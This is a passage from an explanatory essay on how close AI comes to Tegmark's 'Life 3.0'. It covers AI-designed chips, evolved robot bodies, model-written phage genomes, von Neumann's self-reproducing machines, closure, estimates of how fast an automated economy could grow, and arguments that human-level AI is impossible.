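Verkor's next system answers that last objection fairly well. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes how the system spent 80 hours designing an inference accelerator, a circuit that makes a finished AI model run faster. The accelerator uses TurboQuant, a Google method for compressing a language model's working memory, and the team knew of no existing hardware for it. People chose the method, the target device and the clock speed, and left most of the architecture to the agents. The target was an FPGA, a chip whose circuits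 engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and the agents arranged the design to limit slow signals between the chip's four separate pieces of silicon.

Verkor had few simulation servers, so its full test of a small language model covered only 64 tokens, or a few dozen words. The agents had also started to check their work too much. When asked how many arithmetic units the design contained, they might spend 20 minutes rechecking an answer they already had. Krishna and colleagues found that the main bottleneck was the time people needed to review the work.

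Agents can also improve a mature design. Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *From Seed to BLOOM*, started with BOOM, an open-source processor that researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere had been developing for more than a decade. In less than a month, their agents made it 2.34 times as fast on a standard set of programs. It completed 85 per cent more instructions per tick, and its clock ran 27 per cent faster:

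1.85 × 1.27 ≈ 2.35

At first the agents aimed only to increase the number of instructions executed per clock cycle. One of their designs executed 74 per cent more, but its critical path was 2.5 times as long, so it would have run at only about 70 per cent of the original speed. The agents made real progress only after the researchers changed the target to total running time.

The size of the gain depends on the manufacturing process. The agents tuned the timing for an old, publicly documented 130-nanometre process. When Cui and colleagues tried the design in a commercial 16-nanometre process, its critical path was about 14 per cent longer than BOOM's, which would reduce the gain to about 1.6 times. They could not let the agents correct this because the factory's data was confidential. Lack of access to such data may limit outside researchers more than their agents' ability does, though a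 company that owns the model and has a licence for the data would not have this problem.

### Jalapeño, a chip for OpenAI's own models

OpenAI's Jalapeño is the strongest case because the chip has been built. It is also an AI chip, so the models that helped design it belong to the same lineage as the ones it runs. When OpenAI (2026) announced the chip in June, engineering samples were running one of its coding models in the lab.

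AI improved parts of the chip rather than inventing it. Tom's Hardware lists the gains over human baselines that OpenAI disclosed in August:

| Part of the chip | Improvement with AI |
|---|---|
| Multiplier for 16-bit numbers | 56% |
| Block that multiplies and adds 4-bit numbers | 21% |
| Accumulator, which keeps running totals in 32 bits | 10% |
| Matrix unit | 10% smaller |
| SIMD unit, which applies one instruction to many numbers | 8% smaller |

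The 56 per cent figure is for a single small circuit, and the gains for whole units are much lower. *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis by Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that OpenAI did not give the exact conditions behind the area savings. OpenAI has not said that AI invented the architecture, which Tom's Hardware credits to people.

AI also helped program the finished chip. OpenAI reports in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that AI-written code for selected parts of one model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. Across three models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia systems OpenAI chose for comparison. Nobody has published how much of that advantage came from AI's help. Shan and colleagues think Nvidia's newer Rubin chips are a fairer comparison,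 and by their figures Jalapeño and Rubin produce almost the same output per dollar.

OpenAI says that Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, whereas Shan and colleagues count about 16. Both can be right, because they start at different points. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on OpenAI's conference talk, says the nine months began with the first RTL. Combining the accounts gives this timeline:

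| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team, and design work begins |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept |
| About February 2025 | First RTL, nine months before tape-out |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes test results |
| 2027 | Production gradually increases |

To add to the confusion, Shan and colleagues also use "9 months" for the time from tape-out to the published results.

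A leading-edge chip usually takes 18 to 36 months, including work on the architecture, so the longer count is the better comparison. By that count, Jalapeño was developed quickly, but not several times faster than normal. AI was only one reason for the speed. OpenAI also had a strong team, spent heavily and relied on its partner Broadcom to help turn the design into silicon.

According to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, the chip is not designed for training, so OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia and other suppliers to create new models. A future OpenAI model could run on hardware that earlier models helped to design, but it would have been trained on other companies' chips. OpenAI is already developing a second generation of Jalapeño and planning a third.

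### Redwood, Frostbite and the autumn of 2026

Architect Labs, a startup in Palo Alto, gave AI a larger share of the design. Two human architects wrote the specification for Redwood, an AI accelerator for robots and drones that the company announced in August. The company says AI then wrote and verified the logic and produced the firmware, all in under two weeks. Redwood runs models with over a billion parameters, but only on an FPGA. The company projected that a dedicated Redwood chip would do 3.4 times as much work per watt as a small Nvidia computer, but nobody had manufactured one.

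In November the company announced Frostbite, a general-purpose processor for which AI agents chose the architecture and instruction set as well. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* describes how the agents read papers, built simple models and chose an unusual approach from 1990. In this approach, a program is a network of nodes that the chip can rewrite in any order. The agents' first plan ran to 141 pages and contained many physically impossible estimates. Once they had a circuit design to measure, they tried 58 improvements and kept 37.

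People still chose the 25 programs that Frostbite had to run well. In simulation, it did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a conventional processor core of similar size, or 3.83 times as much on the 15 programs the agents had not used for tuning. The second figure better predicts how it would perform on new software. But Architect Labs will not name the core it used for comparison, and neither Frostbite nor Redwood had been manufactured by the time of the announcement.

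On 30 September OpenAI and Synopsys, one of the three companies that dominate chip-design software, agreed to develop a specialised model that would operate Synopsys' tools. They gave no release date.

| Project | What people decided | What AI did | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | Architecture, logic and layout goals | Placed blocks | Manufactured chips |
| Jalapeño | Architecture and performance goals | Improved circuits, explored designs and helped with verification | Manufactured samples |
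| Design Conductor | Specification and basic architecture | Detailed design, logic, verification and layout | Layout in an academic kit |
| Design Conductor 2.0 | Method, device and clock speed | Architecture, logic, verification and layout | Layout for an FPGA |
| BLOOM | Starting processor and test programs | New features, logic and timing changes | Synthesis and simulation |
| Redwood | Specification | Logic, verification and firmware | Running on an FPGA |
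| Frostbite | Programs to run well | Architecture, instruction set, logic and verification | Simulated layout |

People kept the most control in the two projects whose chips have been manufactured. This is partly because agents that can design a whole chip are about a year old and manufacturing is slow. The newer designs have not been made yet, so nobody knows how many would work. Zang, Song and colleagues wrote in *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (December 2025) that no language-model agent had taken an industrial-grade chip to tape-out without human involvement, and none of these projects has done so since.

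A prototype can expose faults that a short simulation misses. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) had AI agents develop a processor and test it on a real FPGA, a type of reprogrammable chip. One change made the processor faster in a test of 10 repetitions but about 10 per cent slower over 8,000, because a faulty predictor got stuck after 237 repetitions. An agent rejected the change after two runs on the board. People set the goals at each stage and approved the work.

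### Robot bodies

Researchers have used computers to design robot bodies for decades, usually by imitating evolution. *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (2007) describes the GOLEM project, in which Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack evolved simple moving robots in simulation, along with the neural networks that controlled them. A machine then made the plastic body parts automatically, but a person had to fit the motors and controller.

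Agrim Gupta and colleagues at Stanford went further in 2021 by evolving the bodies of simulated robots while each robot learned for itself how to move. Every robot had a body made of jointed limbs and started with no knowledge of how to control it. The robots that learned to move best left offspring with slightly altered bodies, which also had to learn from scratch. Over the generations, the bodies became easier to control, so later robots learned faster than their ancestors. In Tegmark's terms, this resembles Life 2.0 more than Life 3.0, because the robots learned their software but their hardware evolved, and none of them redesigned its own body.

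Some evolution has taken place on real machines. *Seven Sources of Physical AI Capability Formation* (2026) cites experiments that searched for better bodies and controls together on a four-legged robot with adjustable hardware. The robot could take only the shapes its engineers had allowed for. *Self-evolving Embodied AI* (2026) distinguishes reconfiguring a body within its existing design from transforming it into something outside that design. Life 3.0 would need to be able to transform its body, while the four-legged robot only reconfigured its own.

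Language models have also begun to contribute to robot design. *When Search Becomes Memory* (2026) presents a system in which a language model suggests new bodies alongside the random mutations of an evolutionary search. The system also records lessons from each search in a library, so that it can apply them to a different kind of robot. This brings robot design a little closer to engineering, in which designers carry knowledge from one project to the next rather than having to rediscover it, as evolution does.

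*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses Tegmark's three stages to judge this field. It describes a robot that would detect a limit in its own body, such as a sensor that cannot distinguish two kinds of contact, then propose a new part and test whether it helped. Existing studies show some of the necessary abilities separately, including robots that model their own bodies and use those models to recover from damage. But the monograph concludes that none of the studies it reviews combines these abilities, let alone achieves Life 3.0. Robot bodies are well behind chips in this respect because a chip design is already a file that standard software can check, while a body has to cope with friction, wear and collisions, which simulators predict less reliably.

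### Genomes written by a model

In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that AI models trained on DNA had written complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They used a natural virus as a template to guide the models and tested about 300 of the resulting genomes, 16 of which produced working viruses.

The viruses are in one way closer to Life 3.0 than any chip, because they replicate, as Tegmark's definition of life requires. They also need no factory, since an infected bacterium builds new copies by following the genome. Even a good processor design has to be manufactured, which costs millions of dollars.

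But the models did not design themselves, and the viruses they designed are too small to carry a copy of them or inherit their ability to design. The natural virus used as the template has a genome of 5,386 letters, or about 1.3 kilobytes at 2 bits per letter, while the models contain billions of numbers and take up several gigabytes. In a dish of bacteria, the new viruses evolve by mutation and selection like any others, so AI has designed something close to what Tegmark calls Life 1.0.

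Like editing an embryo, using such models to rewrite human genomes would come closer to self-design. But a human genome is about 600,000 times as long as the virus's, so success with the virus is weak evidence that anyone could do this soon.

### How close this comes to self-design

These cases bear most directly on the hardware condition, one of six for full Life 3.0, and Jalapeño partly meets it. OpenAI's models improved circuits in a chip that runs other OpenAI models, so this line of models has designed some of its own hardware. Frostbite suggests that AI could also design a chip's architecture, though it is not an AI chip and may not work as well in silicon as in simulation. No project has yet manufactured a chip that has an AI-led architecture and runs the successors of the AI that designed it.

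These systems also only partly produce their own successors. The models that run on Jalapeño could help design the next generation of chips, but human researchers still direct the development of each new model. The bacteriophages replicate but cannot design anything, and the chips and robots do not replicate.

None of the systems chose its own purpose. Even Frostbite's agents, which had the most freedom, worked to improve performance on programs that people had selected. Zang and colleagues define a scale of autonomy for chip design, and at its highest level AI runs the entire process but a human still defines the intent. A system could therefore reach the top of this scale without meeting the condition on goals.

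The building condition is the furthest from being met. None of these systems can turn its designs into hardware without people. Google and OpenAI both rely on outside factories, a person assembled the GOLEM robots, and laboratory staff and living bacteria produced the viruses.

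## Machines that build their own hardware

No logical barrier prevents machines from meeting the building condition for full Life 3.0. In the 1940s, John von Neumann worked out how a machine could make a complete copy of itself that could make further copies. But he assumed the machine had an endless supply of ready-made parts. A real machine would have to make its parts too, and chips are the hardest to make.

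### Von Neumann's constructor

*Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), which Arthur Burks completed after von Neumann's death, describes a machine that can copy itself without containing a complete plan of itself. A complete plan would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on forever. Von Neumann's machine has four parts. The constructor can read a description of any machine and build that machine from components around it. The copier duplicates a description without interpreting it. The controller switches the other two on in the right order. The fourth part is a tape that describes the other three but not itself.

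Zhang and colleagues set out how the machine reproduces:

1. The controller has the copier make two copies of the tape.
2. The controller has the constructor follow one of these copies, using it up, to build a new constructor, copier and controller.
3. The controller attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it.

The machine avoids the regress by using the tape in two ways. The constructor follows the instructions on the tape, while the copier duplicates them without interpreting them. Similarly, a cookbook doesn't need a recipe for making cookbooks if the kitchen has a photocopier. Versions of the scheme differ in how many copies of the tape they use. Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the original model had two sets of instructions but did not logically need both.

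Cells work in much the same way, though von Neumann devised his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA. In *Mechanical Self-replication*, Lano (2024) matches the constructor to ribosomes, which build proteins by following genetic instructions, and the copier to RNA polymerase, which copies stretches of DNA into RNA. When a cell divides, a different enzyme, DNA polymerase, copies the DNA itself for the offspring, and neither enzyme's copying mechanism depends on what the genes do.

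Von Neumann wanted machines that could do useful work as well as reproduce, according to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines. His scheme includes an extra module for that work, and the tape describes this module too. If an accident changes the module's description, the offspring inherit the change. Damage to the description of the constructor, copier or controller can leave the offspring unable to reproduce. Such a population could evolve by natural selection, as Life 1.0 does. In Life 3.0, the extra module would be a designer that deliberately rewrote the tape before the copier duplicated it.

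A system that can run every possible computer program may still be unable to reproduce, even though a program can print out its own code. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) proved this in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* by designing a cellular automaton in which small read-write heads move along a single row of cells. One head with enough room can carry out any computation that a computer can. But two heads that meet stop immediately, and each head marks the cells it leaves, so any other head that reaches those marks also stops. The heads therefore cannot pass information to each other, and no active pattern can multiply without limit.

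Cotler and colleagues chose the rules of this cellular automaton to prevent replication, which is possible in the real world, since bacteria do it. They also showed that a stronger kind of universality, the ability to simulate every other cellular automaton of the same dimension, does guarantee self-replication. For Life 3.0, their result is still a useful warning that a system can be as good as possible at computing and remain unable to reproduce, because reproduction also depends on what the system can do to its surroundings.

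### Closure and the missing 4 per cent

Von Neumann imagined his machine floating in a container with a practically unlimited supply of elementary parts. Lano's replicator, which exists only in simulation, is also supplied with ready-made parts. It consists of six kinds of small machine that sort, copy and assemble five types of block in a world without gravity. A factory on the ground would have to make its own parts, starting with ore and sunlight.

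Engineers call the share of parts, materials and energy that a self-reproducing system can supply for itself its closure. The idea was central to a 1980 NASA summer study in which engineers and scientists considered how a factory on the Moon might copy itself. They proposed landing a "seed" of about 100 tons that would run on sunlight, mine lunar soil and build a second factory in about a year. They distinguished closure of matter, energy and information, because a factory with the right metals could still fail for lack of power or instructions.

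The group thought that such a factory, which NASA never built, might make 90 to 96 per cent of what it needed. The rest would come from Earth, including microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The group called these "vitamin parts" because, like vitamins in a diet, they were essential in small amounts and hard to make on site.

Closure of 96 per cent sounds almost complete, but the missing 4 per cent can determine how fast the factories multiply. Suppose each factory weighs 100 tons and can build one copy a year, making 96 tons of the copy itself and importing 4 tons of chips. Suppose also that Earth can send 40 tons of chips a year, enough for ten new factories:

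| Year | Factories with 100% closure | Factories with 96% closure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 26 |
| 6 | 64 | 36 |
| 8 | 256 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 76 |

For the first four years, the factories need fewer chips than Earth can send. In the fifth year, 16 factories are ready to build 16 copies but have chips for only ten. From then on the population grows by ten a year, however many factories there are. Even if the factories had stored every spare chip from the early years, ten years of shipments would total 400 tons, enough for only 100 new factories.

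Raising closure to 98 per cent would halve the number of chips each factory needed and double the yearly increase to 20, but the population would still grow by a fixed number each year. To keep doubling, the factories would need either full closure or an outside chip supply that doubled as fast as they did. If the shipments stopped, the factories could build no more copies and would fail as their chips wore out.

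Measuring closure by weight also understates how much a factory cannot make for itself. Computer chips are so light that a factory could make 99 per cent of its own mass and still be unable to make any of the chips that control it.

### What it takes to make a chip

Chips are made from silicon with no more than about one foreign atom per billion. The chip plant builds the circuit in layers over many hundreds of steps, printing a pattern with light and then etching or depositing material. For the finest patterns it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, in which a laser strikes tiny drops of molten tin to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. An EUV machine costs about $300 million and weighs 180 tons, according to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it buys from roughly 5,000 suppliers, which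 have suppliers of their own.

A plant that houses these machines costs more than $10 billion, according to Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025). A white paper by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) puts the cost at tens of billions of dollars, and companies must commit the money years before they can be certain of demand. The supply chain runs through the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, according to Forethought. To make its own chips without outside suppliers, a lineage of machines would have to reproduce most of this network, including the factories that make the lasers, mirrors, gases and pumps.

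Robots' share of this work in 2026 is hard to express as a single number. In an advanced plant, automated carriers on overhead rails move silicon wafers between machines, which process them with little human handling. But technicians install and repair those machines, engineers trace faults, and construction workers build the plant. Robots therefore do much of the routine work of making chips but far less of the work of making chip factories, which is what matters for self-reproduction.

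Better thinking would not remove every delay. A new manufacturing process produces many defective chips, and its thousands of steps can interact in ways that engineers do not fully understand. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* argues that even a perfect analyst would have to run real wafers through the plant to find the causes of the defects. This argument is strong for new processes but weaker for copying a plant that already works, because engineers have already found most of the faults.

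The same distinction applies to Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip plant doubles every four years. At that rate, a $10 billion plant would become an $80 billion plant in 12 years. But the added cost goes toward making better chips, and machines making more of the same chips could keep building the older kind of plant. That would be enough to run the chip-production loop, the slowest of the three feedback loops, because it needs only more chips.

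### Robots that add parts to themselves

Robots can already change their own bodies in a limited way. In 2025 Philippe Martin Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University described what they called robot metabolism. Their robots consist of Truss Links, motorised bars that can change length and have magnets at both ends. Separate links can crawl together and join into flat shapes such as triangles, which can then fold themselves into three-dimensional robots. A robot can also add links it finds or gets from other robots.

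In one test, a robot shaped like a tetrahedron picked up an extra link and used it like a walking stick, which helped it move downhill about two-thirds faster. Lipson had worked on the earlier GOLEM robots, which needed a person to fit their motors, while the new robots can do some of their own assembly.

These robots still depend on ready-made parts, like the machine in von Neumann's container of floating parts. Each link contains a motor, a battery and electronics, all made by people. The robots can rearrange links but cannot make them, so their closure is close to zero by the standard of the lunar factory. A colony of these robots could grow only until it ran out of links.

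Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) points out that a set of factories could reproduce collectively even if no single robot could make another, with some factories making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Today's industrial economy already does this with human help, so several researchers have tried to estimate how fast it could grow if robots and AI replaced its workers.

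### Two estimates of about a year

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who made the Forethought estimate, expect the growth to begin before there are enough robots. In the first stage, AI would direct human manual workers through phones, cameras and microphones. They guess that this would make workers about twice as productive, that better management would roughly triple firms' output, and that office workers moving into manual jobs could double the workforce. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round to about ten times as much physical output. This gain happens only once, because people can't keep getting faster and, unlike robots, can't be manufactured.

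Robots would remove that limit because factories can make them. To estimate how long a population of robots would take to double, Davidson and Hadshar first ask how quickly existing factories produce value equal to their own. Their article gives US manufacturing an output of $2.6 billion in 2022 from $5.4 billion of physical capital. It must mean trillions, but the slip makes no difference to the answer:

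5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

This calculation treats the new machines as idle until the doubling is complete. If they started work at once, capital would grow at a rate of 2.6 ÷ 5.4, or 0.48 a year. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, by that rate gives a doubling time of 1.4 years. Neither version subtracts the cost of replacing worn-out machines, which would lengthen the doubling time.

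Davidson and Hadshar make other adjustments. The time should be longer because human labour accounts for very roughly half the cost of producing new capital, and because complex factories often take more than a year to build. But automated factories could run day and night, which they think would more than make up for the cost of labour. They also suppose that highly capable AI management might cut the time by a factor of 2 to 4, and arrive at an estimate of a year or less. The effect of AI management is the least certain of these adjustments, because nobody has seen a factory run by such managers.

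Their second method asks how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do work worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in:

100,000 ÷ 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or 5 months

Robots could not double that fast, because the $100,000 price of each robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that makes it. Companies might spread that cost over ten years, but robots that had to build a second factory within a year would have to cover all of it in that year. Building a factory in weeks would also be extremely expensive, if it is possible at all. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimated doubling time to one or two years, then lower it to about a year because AI would replace the human office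 work now included in the robot's price.

The two methods agree partly because the adjustments move both estimates towards a year. Forethought's main text gives a doubling time of about a year and its appendix gives "a few years", and either seems defensible. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled in about two.

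Growth could then accelerate as experience made robots cheaper. Across the economy, costs tend to halve with about every three doublings of production. If robots followed the same pattern and their number first doubled in a year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the next three nine months. Thirty doublings would take about six years and multiply the number of robots by a billion.

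Davidson and Hadshar think the Earth might have enough energy for about 10¹⁴ robots. If each used 100 watts, like a human body, they would need 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth. That is a billion times the 100,000 or so humanoids that people had made by 2025. By the time there were that many robots, their number would be doubling about every nine hours. If costs halved with every doubling instead, the robots would eventually double in less than a second, so these trends clearly cannot continue that far. Davidson and Hadshar settle on days or weeks as a limit, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. But an animal's offspring grow from food, and no one has found a comparably simple way to make a chip.

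### Binder's calculation

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used much more detailed data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder started from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The tables cover 402 industries, and Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses the 398 that Binder could match to the product each one makes.

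The calculation comes from another part of von Neumann's work, a theory of how fast an economy can grow if it puts all its output back into production. Imagine an economy that makes only machines. Every 100 machines make new ones at a rate of 80 a year, and 20 a year wear out. The stock therefore grows at a rate of 0.6 a year, and its doubling time is:

0.693 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.2 years

A real economy needs steel to make machines, electricity to make steel, and machines to generate electricity. Let x be a list of how much each industry produces in a year. The fastest steady growth rate, g, is the one that satisfies:

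x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here Ax is the output that industries use up as materials and energy, Dx is what they need to replace worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment they need to grow. A computer finds the mix of industries that lets them all grow together at the highest rate.

Binder calculated this rate for four ways of running the factories. "Current" means that they work as they did when the government surveyed them. At "full production", no machine stands idle during existing shifts. "Emergency" means running around the clock, as in wartime, with normal stops for maintenance. The last column assumes that every machine works all 168 hours of the week, which is a theoretical maximum. The table gives the doubling time in years, with each row adding a cost to those above it:

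| | Current | Full production | Emergency | All 168 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Plus robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Plus time to build | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.73 |
| Plus people consuming part of the output | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. The second row assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does $30 worth of work an hour. A robot working nearly all the time would pay for itself in about six weeks, much sooner than Davidson and Hadshar's more expensive one. Computing power costs even less in the model, where one eight-chip server could replace more than a hundred workers, based on Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain.

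In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would rise from 1 per cent of output to 17 per cent and construction from 5 per cent to nearly 20, while robots and data centres together would make up less than 2 per cent. The result does not depend much on using American data. A coarser version of the calculation gave doubling times between 1.0 and 1.8 years for 16 rich countries, after Binder excluded Ireland and the United Kingdom because of problems with their figures.

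Growth depends heavily on how much of its output the economy invests. If people consumed half of the output, the economy would grow roughly half as fast as if it invested everything, and Binder estimates that it would double every 20 months. Today Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder argues that investment is low because extra factories are of little use without extra workers, and that competition would push it up once robots could staff the factories. If two countries started with equal output and could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by investing everything, then after two years a country that did so would have more than twice the output of one that invested half.

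An economy could not grow this fast immediately, because it has too few factories that make machines and metal. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition to faster growth, using energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size. If all plants ran around the clock, half of output were invested and construction typically took six months, energy output would double in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3.

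Starting with far less investment would delay growth by only about seven years in a simpler version of the model. Total output would double in about five years if investors put 13 per cent of national income into the automated sector, and in about 12 if they put in 0.1 per cent. The smaller investment is 1/130 of the larger, and it takes only about seven doublings to make up that difference.

### Energy, ore and time to build

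Oil would run out first. Binder estimates that the world has used about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover roughly 1,500 billion more. Duplicating everything the world has built would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and quintupling it would take more oil than remains. There is far more coal, but burning it on this scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

The reply is to switch to electricity, which would slow growth. With factories running around the clock and equipment at the prices expected in 2030, Binder finds a doubling time of 1.4 years on nuclear power and 1.5 on solar panels with four hours of battery storage, compared with 0.88 on fossil fuels. These figures don't include construction delays. Four hours of storage would not get a solar-powered factory through the night, so doubling on solar may take longer. The slowdown allowed for energy in the table is considerably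 smaller than these figures imply, and Binder accepts in a later essay that an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

Metals are less of a problem. Copper is probably the most important constraint, because the average copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to about 0.5 per cent now. Below roughly 0.1 per cent, the copper is scattered through ordinary rock instead of forming its own minerals, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium, which is extremely abundant in the Earth's crust, can replace copper in most electrical equipment, with wires that are thicker but weigh half as much. Mining is also a small part of the economy. In Binder's model, if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed ten times as much equipment, each doubling would take only about a week longer.

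Construction time is more important, because a half-built factory makes nothing while the rest of the economy doubles. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Builders add materials gradually, so the average part sits unused for about half the construction time. Even if every structure took four years to build, Binder's emergency economy would double in about 17 months, before accounting for costlier energy. In an interview with Forethought, Binder also discussed why cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit a fast-growing economy. If everything doubles each year, about half of all buildings are less than a year old, so a structure that lasts five years is nearly as useful as one that lasts fifty.

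The model fits chips less well. In the essay, Binder claims that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing would not slow growth significantly, but in the technical series the doubling time lengthens from 1.2 to 2.1 years with factories running as they do now. The model also takes its equipment figures from only about 70 broad industries, so it assumes that a leading chip plant needs the same equipment per dollar of output as the rest of the electronics industry.

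A more basic difficulty is that the tables measure closure in dollars, as the lunar study measured it by weight. An industry that makes up a small share of spending can still be slow to expand. If ASML's suppliers could not double their output in a year, paying them more might not help much, and the whole system would slow down as the factories on the Moon did. The best reply is that the shortage would attract enormous investment, since robots could build many plants at once, and that starting a slow industry's expansion early can offset its delays. That could well work after a few years, but the tables don't settle it, because they record what industries buy and not how quickly each could copy itself.

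Binder has a similar reply to the objection that people would still have to do some of the work. If robots could do 19 out of 20 tasks, people could all move to the remaining one, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That is just over four doublings, during which engineers could work on automating the last task. The argument works well for tasks that most people can learn, but less well for a task like repairing an EUV machine, which takes years of training.

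### Possible or likely

Binder accepts that government regulation would slow growth but doubts that regulation could stop it, because a country that banned automated factories would fall behind its neighbours in wealth and military strength. Even if the United States and China agreed to a ban, they would have to keep every other country from breaking it.

Competition would probably make some country want rapid growth, but expecting that country to achieve it assumes that an automated economy could start almost anywhere. That assumption is more accurate for steelworks than for chip plants. Only a few countries make the most advanced chips and the machines that print them, so those countries could restrict everyone else's growth for as long as they agreed to. A rival could build its own supply chain, but that would probably take many years.

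Economists who doubt that growth could be so fast often start from history. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that much higher rates should seem less plausible because advanced economies already struggle to sustain growth of about 3 per cent a year, which doubles output in 23 years. Binder replies that growth in rich countries has depended on new ideas because nobody could manufacture more workers, while growth in his model needs no new ideas. If robots can do all the work, that answers the historical argument fairly well, since no past economy has had such a workforce.

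*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, gave about even odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by the end of this century. It defined explosive growth as output rising at least 30 per cent above its previous peak in a year, a rate that would double output in about 2.6 years. The review warned that such forecasts apply economic models well beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

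The strongest criticism comes from *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Grilo, 2026), which argues that Binder's analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The technical series comes close to agreeing, since it argues that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and accepts that they may be right.

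Binder's essay argues that robots would follow from human-level AI. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and people have long done skilled work, including surgery, through remote-controlled machines. In this view, the machines lacked a mind to control them, and any AI that could do every remote job could operate a robot. This is plausible for much factory work. But a surgeon's remote-controlled arm has a team beside it to clean, adjust and repair it, and a self-reproducing economy would need robots that could do those jobs too.

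## The objection that human-level AI is unlikely

Tegmark's argument depends on machines taking over the work of designing and building machines. That may never happen if AI cannot match people at intellectual work, and critics doubt that it will for several reasons. Some argue that human-level AI is impossible in principle. Others think it is possible but very far off. Still others deny that "general intelligence" is a single thing that a machine could reach. These claims need different evidence. A forecast can be checked once its date passes, but refuting an impossibility argument requires finding a faulty step or building the machine.

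### Arguments that it is impossible

The oldest of these arguments comes from mathematical logic. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for proving theorems from them. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to write, for any formal system F that covers basic arithmetic, a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F proved G, F would be inconsistent, because it could also prove that this proof exists, contrary to G. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.

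The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this rules out a mechanical mind, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A computer that does mathematics is equivalent to a formal system, because everything it can prove follows from its program.
2. If that system is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
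3. A human mathematician can see that the sentence is true.
4. So no computer can do everything a human mathematician can.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already found the flaw in 1960, in reply to an earlier version of the argument. The mathematician can see only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent, and nobody could establish this for a program complicated enough to match a human mind. Gödel's theorem also applies only to consistent systems, and human reasoning may not be consistent. Even if the argument worked, a machine that could not prove its own Gödel sentence might still be excellent at designing chips.

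Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith start from physics instead. They accept that the mind is entirely physical, but deny that anyone could ever build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI that is roughly human-level. The argument in Landgrebe and Smith (2026), *Why machines will still not rule the world*, comes to this:

1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, a living body in a natural and social environment. Such a system keeps changing, never settles into equilibrium and has no fixed set of possible states.
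2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. Computers can only run mathematical models.
4. So no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

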